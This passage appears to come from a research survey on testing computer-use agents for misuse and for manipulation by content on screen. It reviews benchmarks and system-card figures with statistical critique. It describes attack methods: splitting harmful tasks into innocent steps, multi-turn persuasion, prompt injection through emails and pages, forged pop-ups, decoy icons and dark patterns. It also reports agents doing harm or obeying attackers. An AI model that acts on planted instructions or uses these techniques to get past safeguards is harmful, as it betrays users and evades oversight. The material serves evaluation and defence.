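Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, followed this design with 250 pairs of tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop, a code-sharing platform and a shop's management system. The harmful tasks cover misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. The researchers wrote 150 of the pairs by hand, produced the other 100 with help from a language model, and reviewed them all. (OS-Harm, a later test, puts misuse tasks on a desktop.) Human graders sorted two agents' runs on the handwritten harmful tasks into four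 levels:

| Agent | Refused at once | Refused after starting | Tried and failed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.8% | 45.1% | 29.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 77.1% | 22.2% |

Qwen2-VL refused almost none of the tasks but completed fewer than a quarter of them, so a low completion rate doesn't show that an agent refuses to do harm. Most of Claude's refusals came after it had begun a task. Tur and colleagues count these as refusals, which gives Claude an attempt rate of 36%. If every run that Claude started counts as an attempt, the rate is 81%. The difference matters if the agent has already posted or sent something by the time it stops.

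SafeArena's best-known result, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o completed, is 34.7% in the paper's abstract but 22.8% in its conclusion. The lower figure comes from an automatic check of the outcome on all 250 tasks. The higher one seems to come from an AI judge that read the runs, probably for only the 150 handwritten tasks, because 52 out of 150 is 34.7% and no whole number of tasks out of 250 gives that percentage.

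The standard objection to refusal scores is that an agent can win by refusing everything. Harmless twins are the reply, and Tur and colleagues build them into a "normalized safety score". It uses only the pairs in which the agent managed the harmless task:

$$\text{safety score} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs in which the agent completed both tasks}}{\text{pairs in which it completed the harmless task}}$$

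Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0%, GPT-4o 31.7% and Qwen2-VL 21.5%. An agent gets less credit for incompetence under this score, because it has shown that it can do work of that kind. This only partly solves the problem, since an agent that completed five harmless tasks and refused the other 495 would score 100%. The score should therefore be reported with the completion rate on harmless tasks.

The harmless twins also do not match the harmful tasks exactly. Some agents completed a harmful task but failed its harmless twin, in one case because the harmless product was further down an alphabetical list and the agent had to scroll to find it.

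### Refusing in chat and complying in a browser

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat may still carry it out in a browser. Kumar and colleagues measured this difference in 2024. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that 12% of harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded in chat. When the same model controlled a browser, 74% succeeded with a plain request and 100% with a combination of jailbreaks. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model had refused on its own.

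Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MLA-Trust*, broadened the comparison to 13 agents and tested their truthfulness, controllability, safety and privacy. An, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is Local*, summarise *MLA-Trust* as finding that turning a model into a GUI agent made it less trustworthy, and that over several steps the agent carried out requests the model alone would have refused.

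Tur and colleagues suspect that the same model behaves so differently in conversation and as an agent because of a mismatch in its training. Models learn to refuse mainly in conversation, and may have seen few harmful requests surrounded by screenshots, accessibility trees and page code. This explanation fits SafeArena's most surprising cases, in which agents posted openly abusive messages even though the harm was obvious from the requests.

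Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, point instead to the software around the model, including its standing instructions, the way it routes tool calls and the permissions it grants. They ran 2,653 harmful cases through three agent frameworks, testing different models in each. One framework was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they ran with other companies' models. The table shows the share of cases in which an AI judge found that the agent had done harm.

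| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenClaw | In IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |

Feng and colleagues highlight a rate of 73.63% in their abstract, for another model in Claude Code, but several of the combinations here are worse. In their own results, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.6 both did more harm in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, which contradicts their conclusion that harm was consistently rarer in Claude Code than in the other two frameworks. No framework was safest for every model, so an assessor has to test the exact combination that the user will run.

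These results are strong evidence that the surrounding software matters, but they don't rule out the training explanation. They also don't explain the low rates. Qwen2.5-72B may have refused in Claude Code or may have failed at the tasks, and AgentHazard can't distinguish the two because it has neither a separate refusal rate nor matching harmless tasks. The agents worked mostly through command lines and files, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents that use graphical interfaces.

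It is hard to say whether the newest models still have the gap between chat and computer use. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that jailbreaks are more severe in GUI agents than in chat models, but they cite studies from 2023 and 2024. The closest recent comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Without any extra instructions, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of harmful election requests safely in single messages, and the model handled 95.69% of risky requests about disordered eating safely. When it controlled a computer, the model refused 85.71% of harmful tasks. A gap probably remains, smaller than GPT-4o's, but the computer figure may be lower only because those tasks were harder to judge. Testing this properly would require giving a current model the same requests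 in both settings.

### What developers report

Anthropic's computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks in three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The agent has both screen and command-line tools. Anthropic also tests Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 harmless or dual-use ones, running each request ten times. The figure for Opus 4.8 below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the rest come from the September card.

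| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | – | – |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly by refusing to compile information on private individuals and to produce fraudulent documents. Mythos 5.1, released less than two months after Opus 5, refused fewer of the computer tasks. Newer and more capable models don't necessarily refuse more, though the difference here is about nine tasks out of 112 and shouldn't be given much weight.

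The two tests also rank the models differently. Opus 5 is best on the computer tasks and worst on the malicious coding requests, so a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the other. Results from separate cards are also hard to compare, because Anthropic updated the coding test between the July card, in which Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests, and the September card, in which it refused 83.6%.

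The computer-use figures measure only refusals, so it's unclear how far the agents got with the tasks they accepted. Because Anthropic reports no matched harmless computer tasks, the high refusal rates could include some excess caution. The coding test has such a comparison, and the models seldom refused permitted work. All these rates exclude the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, which may block some requests that the model alone would accept.

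Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has less safety training, to learn what the model could do if its refusals failed. In one test, this version runs a deceptive political campaign over several simulated weeks on imitation social networks that ban accounts and limit posting. Mythos 5.1's median scores in the test's two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The scores show that a missed refusal could matter more with the newer model, though they don't establish that the campaigns would persuade real people, because the targets were simulated users.

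OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives less detail. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when an agent receives harmful requests, such as help with fraud or with planning a violent attack, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests unnecessarily. Testers hope to see both improvements together, but the overview gives no rates, so readers can't compare Astra with the Claude models. Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and these results may not apply to them.

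### Persuasion and disguise

A malicious user who gets a refusal will probably reword the request and try again. An and colleagues built a test called AXIS to find out which changes make an agent more likely to comply. It has 43 harmful cases, each based on a captured phone screen and an outcome that the agent should prevent, such as a money transfer without informed consent. They varied how openly the user named the harm and whether the request came in one message or built up over four turns.

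Each version ran under two sets of instructions. One only described the model's job as a GUI assistant, and the other added a short order to refuse risky operations. An AI judge and two human reviewers decided whether the model's replies helped towards the harmful outcome. The table gives the share of single messages, or of whole conversations, that succeeded in getting such help.

| Request | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.7-Plus |
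|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Plain | 33.7% | 40.1% | 76.7% |
| Four turns | Plain | 53.5% | 62.8% | 79.1% |
| One message | With safety order | 23.8% | 14.5% | 37.2% |
| Four turns | With safety order | 44.2% | 34.9% | 58.1% |

The safety order helped every model, but with it in place, four-turn conversations succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than single messages. The rise could come partly or wholly from giving the model four chances to fail instead of one, rather than from persuasion. If Claude failed independently on 23.8% of messages, it would fail at least once in four messages 66% of the time, which is more than the 44.2% that An and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough, since early turns may be milder than a full request. The distinction makes little difference to a company deploying the agent, because a malicious user can always send four messages.

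Disguising the request had a smaller effect. With the safety order, disguised single messages succeeded more often than open ones, by 9.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 points each for Claude and GPT. Without it, open requests succeeded slightly more often with Claude and GPT. An and colleagues infer that the order works mainly when the user names the harm. That is plausible, but each percentage is based on 86 messages, so a 3.5-point difference is three messages.

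AXIS also has 23 harmless scenarios. With the safety order, Claude and Qwen refused none of them and GPT refused 2.2%. That is encouraging, although a model that wrongly refused one harmless request in ten would still have about a 9% chance of passing all 23. An and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a robustness score:

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{attack success rate}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{over-refusal rate})$$

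An agent that refuses everything scores only 50%, so this formula deals with the objection better than SafeArena's does. But it can make a poor result look good. Qwen scores 81.4% even though it helped with more than a third of the harmful messages.

AXIS measures replies, so it can't establish whether an agent would complete a harmful task on a live phone. It does offer an outside check on Anthropic's own test, in which Opus 4.8 failed to refuse about 18% of harmful tasks. In AXIS, under plain instructions, the same model helped with 36% of openly harmful messages. The tasks differ, so neither figure is wrong, but a buyer who had seen only one would think the risk was known more precisely than it is.

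### Harm in innocent-looking steps

A user can also avoid naming the harm by giving the agent one ordinary step at a time, such as opening a forum, starting a post or pasting some text. Tur and colleagues tried this on 49 harmful tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. A person had up to three attempts to split each task into such steps, and succeeded with all 49 after an average of 1.26 attempts.

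A related trick is to start the agent on a page near the end of the task and ask it to do only what remains. In SafeArena's tests, this raised Claude's completion of harmful tasks from about 8% to 15%, while its refusal rate fell only from 58% to 54%. Much of the increase may have come from the shorter task being easier, but a tester who recorded only completion could have attributed all of it to weaker refusals.

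AgentHazard makes division into steps its main subject. Each case looks like routine work, such as debugging or maintenance, but the agent can finish it only by doing harm, for example by leaking data or destroying files. The right response is to notice where the steps lead and stop. (One of the ten ways of disguising the harm puts instructions in files that the agent reads, which is closer to prompt injection than to misuse.)

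Feng and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, over successive steps. After the first step, the judge found harm in 23% of cases in IFlow, 30% in OpenClaw and 34% in Claude Code. After the third step, the rates were 68%, 68% and 45%, so a test that stopped after one step would have missed much of the harm.

The researchers also gave the written steps to four guard models, which are classifiers that flag dangerous requests. Given only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the cases. Given all the steps, the best flagged 27% and the others 15% to 17%. A filter that checks only the user's requests is therefore weak protection here, though one that also checked the agent's actions might do better.

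It can reasonably be argued that divided tasks are an unfair test, because a person who works out the steps and leaves only the clicking to the agent is responsible for the harm and has gained little. This argument is stronger for one forum post than for a thousand, since the effort of clicking is what limits large-scale harassment. A test should make clear what the agent could know. An agent that has seen all the steps in one session can fairly lose marks for missing the pattern. But it may have no way to notice the pattern if the user spreads the steps over several sessions, which only the company that runs the service could connect.

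### Requests that could be harmless

Some tasks are harmful or legitimate depending on who is asking. Security staff, for example, scan their own networks for weaknesses using the same tools as attackers. Testers call such tasks dual-use, and Anthropic includes network scanning and website testing among the coding requests Claude should help with.

SafeArena avoids the difficulty by using only tasks whose wording reveals the harm. This excludes tasks such as deleting every post by one forum member, an example Tur and colleagues give. The user could be a moderator removing a harasser's posts or someone harassing that member. The agent would have to read the posts to find out, and it may not be able to see whether the user has the authority to delete them.

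Such tasks need more categories than "refused" and "complied". AXIS sets an expected response for each type of risk, such as asking for confirmation or leaving out private details. A tester could also run the deletion task without an explanation, with a claim to be the moderator, and with a moderator's badge visible in the account. A good agent should treat these versions differently. The claim alone is a known weak point, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

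How an agent should respond can even depend on the user's account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, including on dual-use requests. A tester with an unflagged account may therefore get more help than a flagged user would, and should record which kind of account they used.

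## Testing whether on-screen content can mislead or take over an agent

An agent can also do harm when its user has honest intentions. Suppose a driver asks an agent to renew a car insurance policy, which requires it to use an inbox, the insurer's website and a payment page. On any of these screens, a stranger or a business may have placed content that changes what the agent does. Testers plant such content and record how the agent responds.

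### Why an agent can mistake a stranger's text for an order

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a well-written program looks up a customer in a database, it sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if it looks like one. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the screenshots and the text of web pages as one long sequence, and its next action depends on all of it.

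Developers mark which parts of the model's input came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train the model to give the user's words priority. Because the markers are themselves just more input, they make the right response more likely but don't guarantee it. By contrast, an operating system that denies a program access to a file does so every time.

The labels are also too coarse for a screen. A screenshot enters the model as one image with one label, even though it may show the user's own notes, a real message from the bank, an advertisement and a scammer's comment. The image doesn't record who wrote each part, so an agent can't easily keep track of where its input came from. Jones and colleagues also found this weakness.

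An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on the screen, because much office work consists of following them. A form states how to enter a date, a page asks the visitor to scroll down before continuing, and a user may tell the agent to "do whatever the insurer's email asks". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, call this the dual nature of such content: the agent needs it to do the task, but an attacker can also write in it. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, and it will sometimes be wrong.

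### Four ways to mislead an agent

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent may read. While looking for the renewal notice, the agent might open another email with instructions to send copies of the policy documents to an outside address. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email or post a comment. Anthropic points out that one planted page can compromise any agent that processes it.

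A false system message imitates a security warning or permission request and implies that work can't continue until someone responds. Agents routinely meet real dialogs of this kind and have to clear them before they can continue. An attacker therefore only has to make it look as if the machine has stopped, and doesn't need to pose as the user. Any web page can draw a fake dialog inside its own area, but covering a phone's whole screen takes more access, such as through a malicious app.

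Altered images can make an agent misread the screen. In the older method, an attacker makes small, calculated changes to an image's pixels that a person would hardly notice but that lead the model to interpret the image differently. This usually requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. A newer method adds harmless-looking icons near the real button to get the agent to click the wrong one. Because the image contains no instructions, a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect it.

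Deceptive interface design, often called dark patterns, comes from the business that owns the page. An insurer, for example, might tick the box for breakdown cover in advance, print "continue without cover" in pale grey, or put an automatic price rise in the fine print. Companies developed these tricks to use on people, long before agents existed. An agent may fall for them because the pre-selected route is the quickest way to finish the task.

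### What a tester has to decide first

A test starts with a threat model, which defines who the attacker is and what they can change. In *MobileWorldSafety*, the attacker can send messages, publish posts and supply files, but can't alter the agent's standing instructions, the user's request or the phone's software. Other tests let the attacker replace the agent's screenshot. A high attack success rate in those tests is weaker evidence of practical risk, because few real attackers can replace what the agent sees.

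The tester then chooses where to put the attack. If the agent can finish the task without seeing it, a low attack success rate may only reflect that the agent never saw it. For its browser test, Anthropic therefore selects environments in which the agent always views the planted content. This isolates the agent's resistance to attacks but doesn't measure how often agents encounter them in ordinary use. The same sentence may also affect an agent differently depending on whether it appears in a screenshot, the page's code or a tool's reply.

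The number of attempts an attacker gets, and whether the attacker learns from them, can affect a test result more than the choice of model. A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare models fairly and with little effort, but developers can train against known attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker revises the attack after each failure. Testers can also tune attacks on an older model and run them unchanged on a newer one, but this tends to make the newer model look more secure than it is, because nobody has looked for its particular weaknesses.

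Harm and task success need separate scores, since an agent can obey the attacker and still finish the user's job. In the insurance case there are four possible outcomes:

| | Policy renewed | Policy not renewed |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents sent to the attacker** | The user sees a finished job and probably suspects nothing | The user may investigate and find the leak |
| **Documents kept private** | The result the user wanted | Safe, but the agent was no use |

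A tester who recorded only whether the agent renewed the policy would count the case in the top left cell as a success. *MobileWorldSafety* counts any run that triggers the harm as a successful attack, whether or not the agent completed the user's task. Running the same tasks without an attack is also useful because it shows which failures the attack caused.

Finally, the tester has to choose whether to let the agent's actions take effect. In a live environment, the tester can check afterwards whether, for example, the agent sent an email. In a simpler test, the agent sees a prepared screenshot and names the point it would click, and the attack counts as successful if that point falls inside the attacker's button. A predicted click is reasonable evidence that the agent was misled, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped at the next screen.

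### The first experiments

In early tests reported in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang got agents to click on pop-ups in 86% of cases on average. AEIA-MN, a 2025 attack that used phone notifications, succeeded up to 93% of the time. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so these figures are poor guides to current agents.

WASP, a 2025 test of web agents, has lasted better because it measures whether agents start following an attacker's instructions separately from whether they achieve the attacker's goal. Agents started in up to 86% of cases but succeeded in no more than 17%. Much of that gap arose because the agents were too clumsy to complete the attack, which offers little protection now that agents are more capable.

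### Attacks through ordinary phone apps

*MobileWorldSafety*, from August 2026, comes closest to the conditions real phone users face. Chen, Li and colleagues built 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, including mail, calendar, messages, maps and shopping. Each task starts with a harmless request and has one instruction planted in material the agent would naturally read, which may be a private message, a web page, a social post, a stored file or a reply from an outside tool.

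The agents act on a working simulated phone. After each run, a program checks the phone for a specific sign of harm, such as an email to the attacker's address. A language model judges only the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.1% of 76 such cases. The attack success rate counts partly completed attacks as successes and excludes runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

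| Agent | Runs that reached the attack | Carried out in full | Carried out in part | Attack success rate | User's task done, attack resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 59 | 5 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 46 | 12 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
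| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

All four general-purpose models (the first four rows) were more likely to act for the attacker than to finish the user's task safely. Counting only completed attacks would lower Claude's rate from 47.5% to 33.3% and Gemini's from 66.9% to 58.5%, but it would not change the conclusion. The attacks were fixed, so a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

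Instructions in tool replies worked least often with every agent. Those in emails and text messages worked well against all the general models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat such messages as authoritative and seldom question them. The agents were better at resisting requests to spread toxic content or expose someone to physical danger than requests to disrupt work, make up content or disclose private information. This may be because safety training has taught models to notice alarming subjects, and a request to forward a file, for example, doesn't mention any.

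More reasoning didn't reliably help agents resist attacks. Gemini 3 Flash fell for 57.9% of the attacks with extended reasoning and 51.2% without it. The extra failures were mostly partial, in runs the model might otherwise have abandoned. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning slightly lowered the attacks' success rate, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the test.

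### Forged warnings and decoy icons

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests attacks that use pop-ups, notifications or boxes drawn over an app, which *MobileWorldSafety* doesn't cover. It tests nine models on 1,083 cases in which a forged alert or other false notice appears partway through a harmless task. In the web, desktop and phone cases, the attack succeeds if the model gives a point inside the attacker's button as the place to click. The click is not carried out.

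The highest rate that Cui and colleagues report, 87.96%, comes from questions about videos, which have little to do with operating a screen. The highest rate on an interface is 84.69%, for GLM-4.6V on the desktop. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the standing instructions in the main test encouraged the agents to obey. The desktop agent was told to trust on-screen prompts as necessary steps, and the phone agent was told to deal with urgent system messages without asking for permission, so an agent that clicked on a forged alert was partly following its operator's instructions.

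Cui and colleagues repeated the whole test with instructions that removed this encouragement and told the agents not to put pop-ups and alerts above the user's task. These results, which the table gives for four of the models, are the better measure of the weakness:

| Model | Web | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 28.6% |
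| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 65.1% | 24.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 48.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Average of all nine | 37.7% | 59.2% | 46.5% |

The rates fell by only about five percentage points on average, so the orders to obey explain a small part of the problem. Desktop agents look the most vulnerable, but the 209 desktop cases come from just 42 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect on that result.

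Scoring by clicks can also miss an agent that has accepted the attacker's instruction. In one desktop case, the model said it would click the forged "Authorize" button but gave a point outside it, so the attack counted as a failure. Cui and colleagues therefore report a second, broader rate, which adds cases where the model missed the target but had adopted the attacker's goal or abandoned the user's task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop, under the original instructions, the click-based rate was 42.6% and the broader rate was 79.0%. The broader rate is too broad to count as a takeover rate, because it includes agents that merely gave up, which fails the user but doesn't help the attacker.

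Gemini 3 Pro did worst of the six agents in *MobileWorldSafety* and best of the nine models on the phone cases here. Some of the difference must come from the methods, since one test executed the actions and the other scored clicks. Still, the results suggest that a model's resistance to deception shouldn't be treated as a single quality, since an agent that dismisses a fake warning may trust an email completely.

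*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding decoy icons to a screenshot makes an agent click the wrong place. One model takes the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct button, and proposes harmless icons to place nearby. A second program pastes them in without covering the button. If the agent still clicks correctly, the search keeps the most promising version and adds more icons, for up to five rounds of three tries each.

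This search made Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of the nine agents in the main comparison, click in the wrong place on about 22% of the screenshots, compared with about 3% for icons placed at random. The agent clicked on a decoy in about 15% of cases. The 15% figure is the relevant one for a takeover, because a wrong click elsewhere disrupts the task without giving the attacker control.

To find out whether the decoys caused the errors, Yang and colleagues kept testing each screenshot after the first successful attack. Two agents clicked the chosen icons in 16% and 23% of further tries, but clicked randomly placed icons in under 1%. Icons developed against one model also worked almost as well against others, so an attacker could practise on a free model. But the test assumes an attacker who knows the exact screen, the agent's current step and the right answer, and who can paste images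 over the screenshot. A dishonest website might manage something similar on its own pages, but is unlikely to manage it on another site, such as a customer's bank.

### Designs that also deceive people

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) compared how six GUI agents and 39 people responded to deceptive design, using 234 web pages with traps such as misleading fine print. The agents were highly vulnerable, particularly when the trap fitted naturally into the page. People missed many of the same traps, so having a person watch the agent work is a weaker check than one might hope.

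Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, in *DECEPTICON* (2025), compared agents with people on 700 web tasks. Manipulative designs steered agents to the unwanted result in more than 70% of tasks, and people in 31% on average. Larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. These results come from 2025 models, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be harder to manipulate.

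These tests are harder to score than tests of prompt injection. Something has clearly gone wrong if the attacker's address receives the policy documents, but an agent that leaves the breakdown cover ticked may have made a mistake or done what the driver wanted. A fair test states the user's wishes in the request, for example "no extras", and pairs each manipulative page with a plain page offering the same choices. The difference between the agent's choices on the two pages measures the effect of the design. Without the plain page, a tester can't tell whether the design misled the agent or the agent would have bought the cover anyway.

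### Developers' figures for desktop control

Anthropic publishes injection results in its models' system cards. The cards cover several surfaces, or kinds of environment, such as a browser, a desktop or a coding tool, and a rate measured on one surface doesn't apply to another. To test direct control of a graphical interface, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks with practice. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The table gives results for models with extended reasoning switched on. The first two rows come from the Claude Opus 4.6 card and the other two from the July 2026 card for Opus 5.

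| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 11 of 14 | 17.3% | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 | 9.7% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

(The earlier card gives percentages of scenarios, such as 78.6%. All of them are multiples of one fourteenth, so the counts in the first two rows follow from the size of the test.)

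The improvement is large, and most of it came from the models, since the rates without safeguards fell more than 30-fold between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The right-hand columns are less comparable because the safeguards differed between the two cards. Anthropic describes the test as harsh because a real attacker seldom gets to practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed.

### What repeated attempts reveal

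The figures for Opus 4.6 look odd together. The attacker won 17.8% of single attempts but, after 200 attempts per scenario, had broken only 78.6% of the scenarios. If every attempt were an independent draw with the same chance of success, ten attempts would already do better than that:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{10} \approx 0.86$$

After 200 attempts, the chance that a scenario had survived would be practically zero. Yet three of the 14 survived. The explanation has to be that the scenarios differ greatly. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of falling to a single attempt, the expected share broken after $n$ attempts in each of $m$ scenarios is

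$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

This is never higher than the first formula gives for the average chance, and it is much lower when a few scenarios account for most of the successes. With all the successes in 11 scenarios, the average rate in those 11 was about 22.7%. The other three aren't necessarily safe. A scenario with a 0.5% chance per attempt would still survive 200 attempts more than a third of the time. (An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't really independent, but learning from failure should raise the number of broken scenarios, so it can't explain why three held out.)

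The same reasoning applies to the result for Opus 5. The 0.54% rate represents about 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, about one attempt in 13 succeeded. A company whose work resembles that scenario therefore faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, and attackers who can choose their targets will look for that kind of work. Testers should publish the rate for each scenario, or at least the worst one.

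### Results in the browser

Anthropic's browser test in the July card has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. It runs in the company's desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, and a program checks whether each attack succeeded. The runs with safeguards used auto mode, which screens incoming content for planted instructions and blocks potentially dangerous actions. All four models used extended reasoning.

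| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 4.8's 0.08% is one successful attempt out of 1,290. Without safeguards, the most capable model in the table, Mythos 5, did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, and the smaller Sonnet 5 did best.

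In an earlier browser test, reported in the card for Opus 4.6, the attacker broke about 2% of 389 scenarios without safeguards. That test used different scenarios and attacks from the one that produced the 63% for Opus 4.8, so comparing the two figures can't show which model was more robust or whether security declined over those few months.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* responded to the model's score of zero by describing it as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. It contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because three different models scored zero with auto mode on, against attacks that succeeded in more than half of the scenarios when used on two unprotected models.

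Auto mode provides much of the protection. With it, Mythos 5 went from 71 broken scenarios to none, with no change in the model. A developer who builds a browser agent on one of these models without equivalent protection should expect results closer to those on the left-hand side of the table, where Opus 5 had 11 broken scenarios.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero failures would be consistent with as many as 2.3% of such tasks being vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample isn't random, most importantly because future attackers will invent attacks that aren't in it. According to the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, testers first developed the attacks in Anthropic's browser test against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July test worked the same way, nobody had tuned its attacks to defeat Opus 5 and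 auto mode together.

Anthropic's coding results show that a low attack success rate can rise sharply between tests. In July, attacks on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, the figures for the same model were 2.68% and 27 scenarios, so a customer who had relied on the July rate would have underestimated the risk nearly fivefold. Possible causes include a stronger attacker and a product feature, included in the September runs, that passes some requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack.

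Gray Swan also runs its own benchmark, which it built with government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark uses attacks that people submitted in public competitions, and it covers coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The percentages below are the estimated chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts. The September version has more scenarios and attacks, so the two halves of the table can't be read as a trend.

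| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust model in the test, with an overall attack success rate of 1.0%, but it was more vulnerable when it controlled a graphical interface. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. Among other companies' models in September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. So browser injection is nearly solved in at most one company's products. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be assumed to hold for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, nor can those for Fable 5.1 be assumed to hold for Claude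 Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

The phone results come from older models, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence against the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for 47.5% of the attacks in *MobileWorldSafety*. In Anthropic's desktop test, 41.8% of single attempts succeeded against it with extended reasoning on. These rates are roughly similar and show that this model was easy to take over, but neither contradicts a much lower rate for Opus 5. Still, the phone results show that a browser test alone doesn't justify extending the claim to phones, particularly since the emails and text messages that worked so well in the phone attacks don't pass through a browser product's safeguards.

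The evidence so far supports only the claim that, with auto mode on, Anthropic's recent models resist nearly all the injection attacks its testers have tried in the browser. Anthropic has called prompt injection far from solved, and even a low success rate matters because attackers can target many agents. If an attacker sends one email to 100,000 agents and the attack works 0.1% of the time, about 100 people lose their documents.

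## Testing for harmful actions during ordinary tasks

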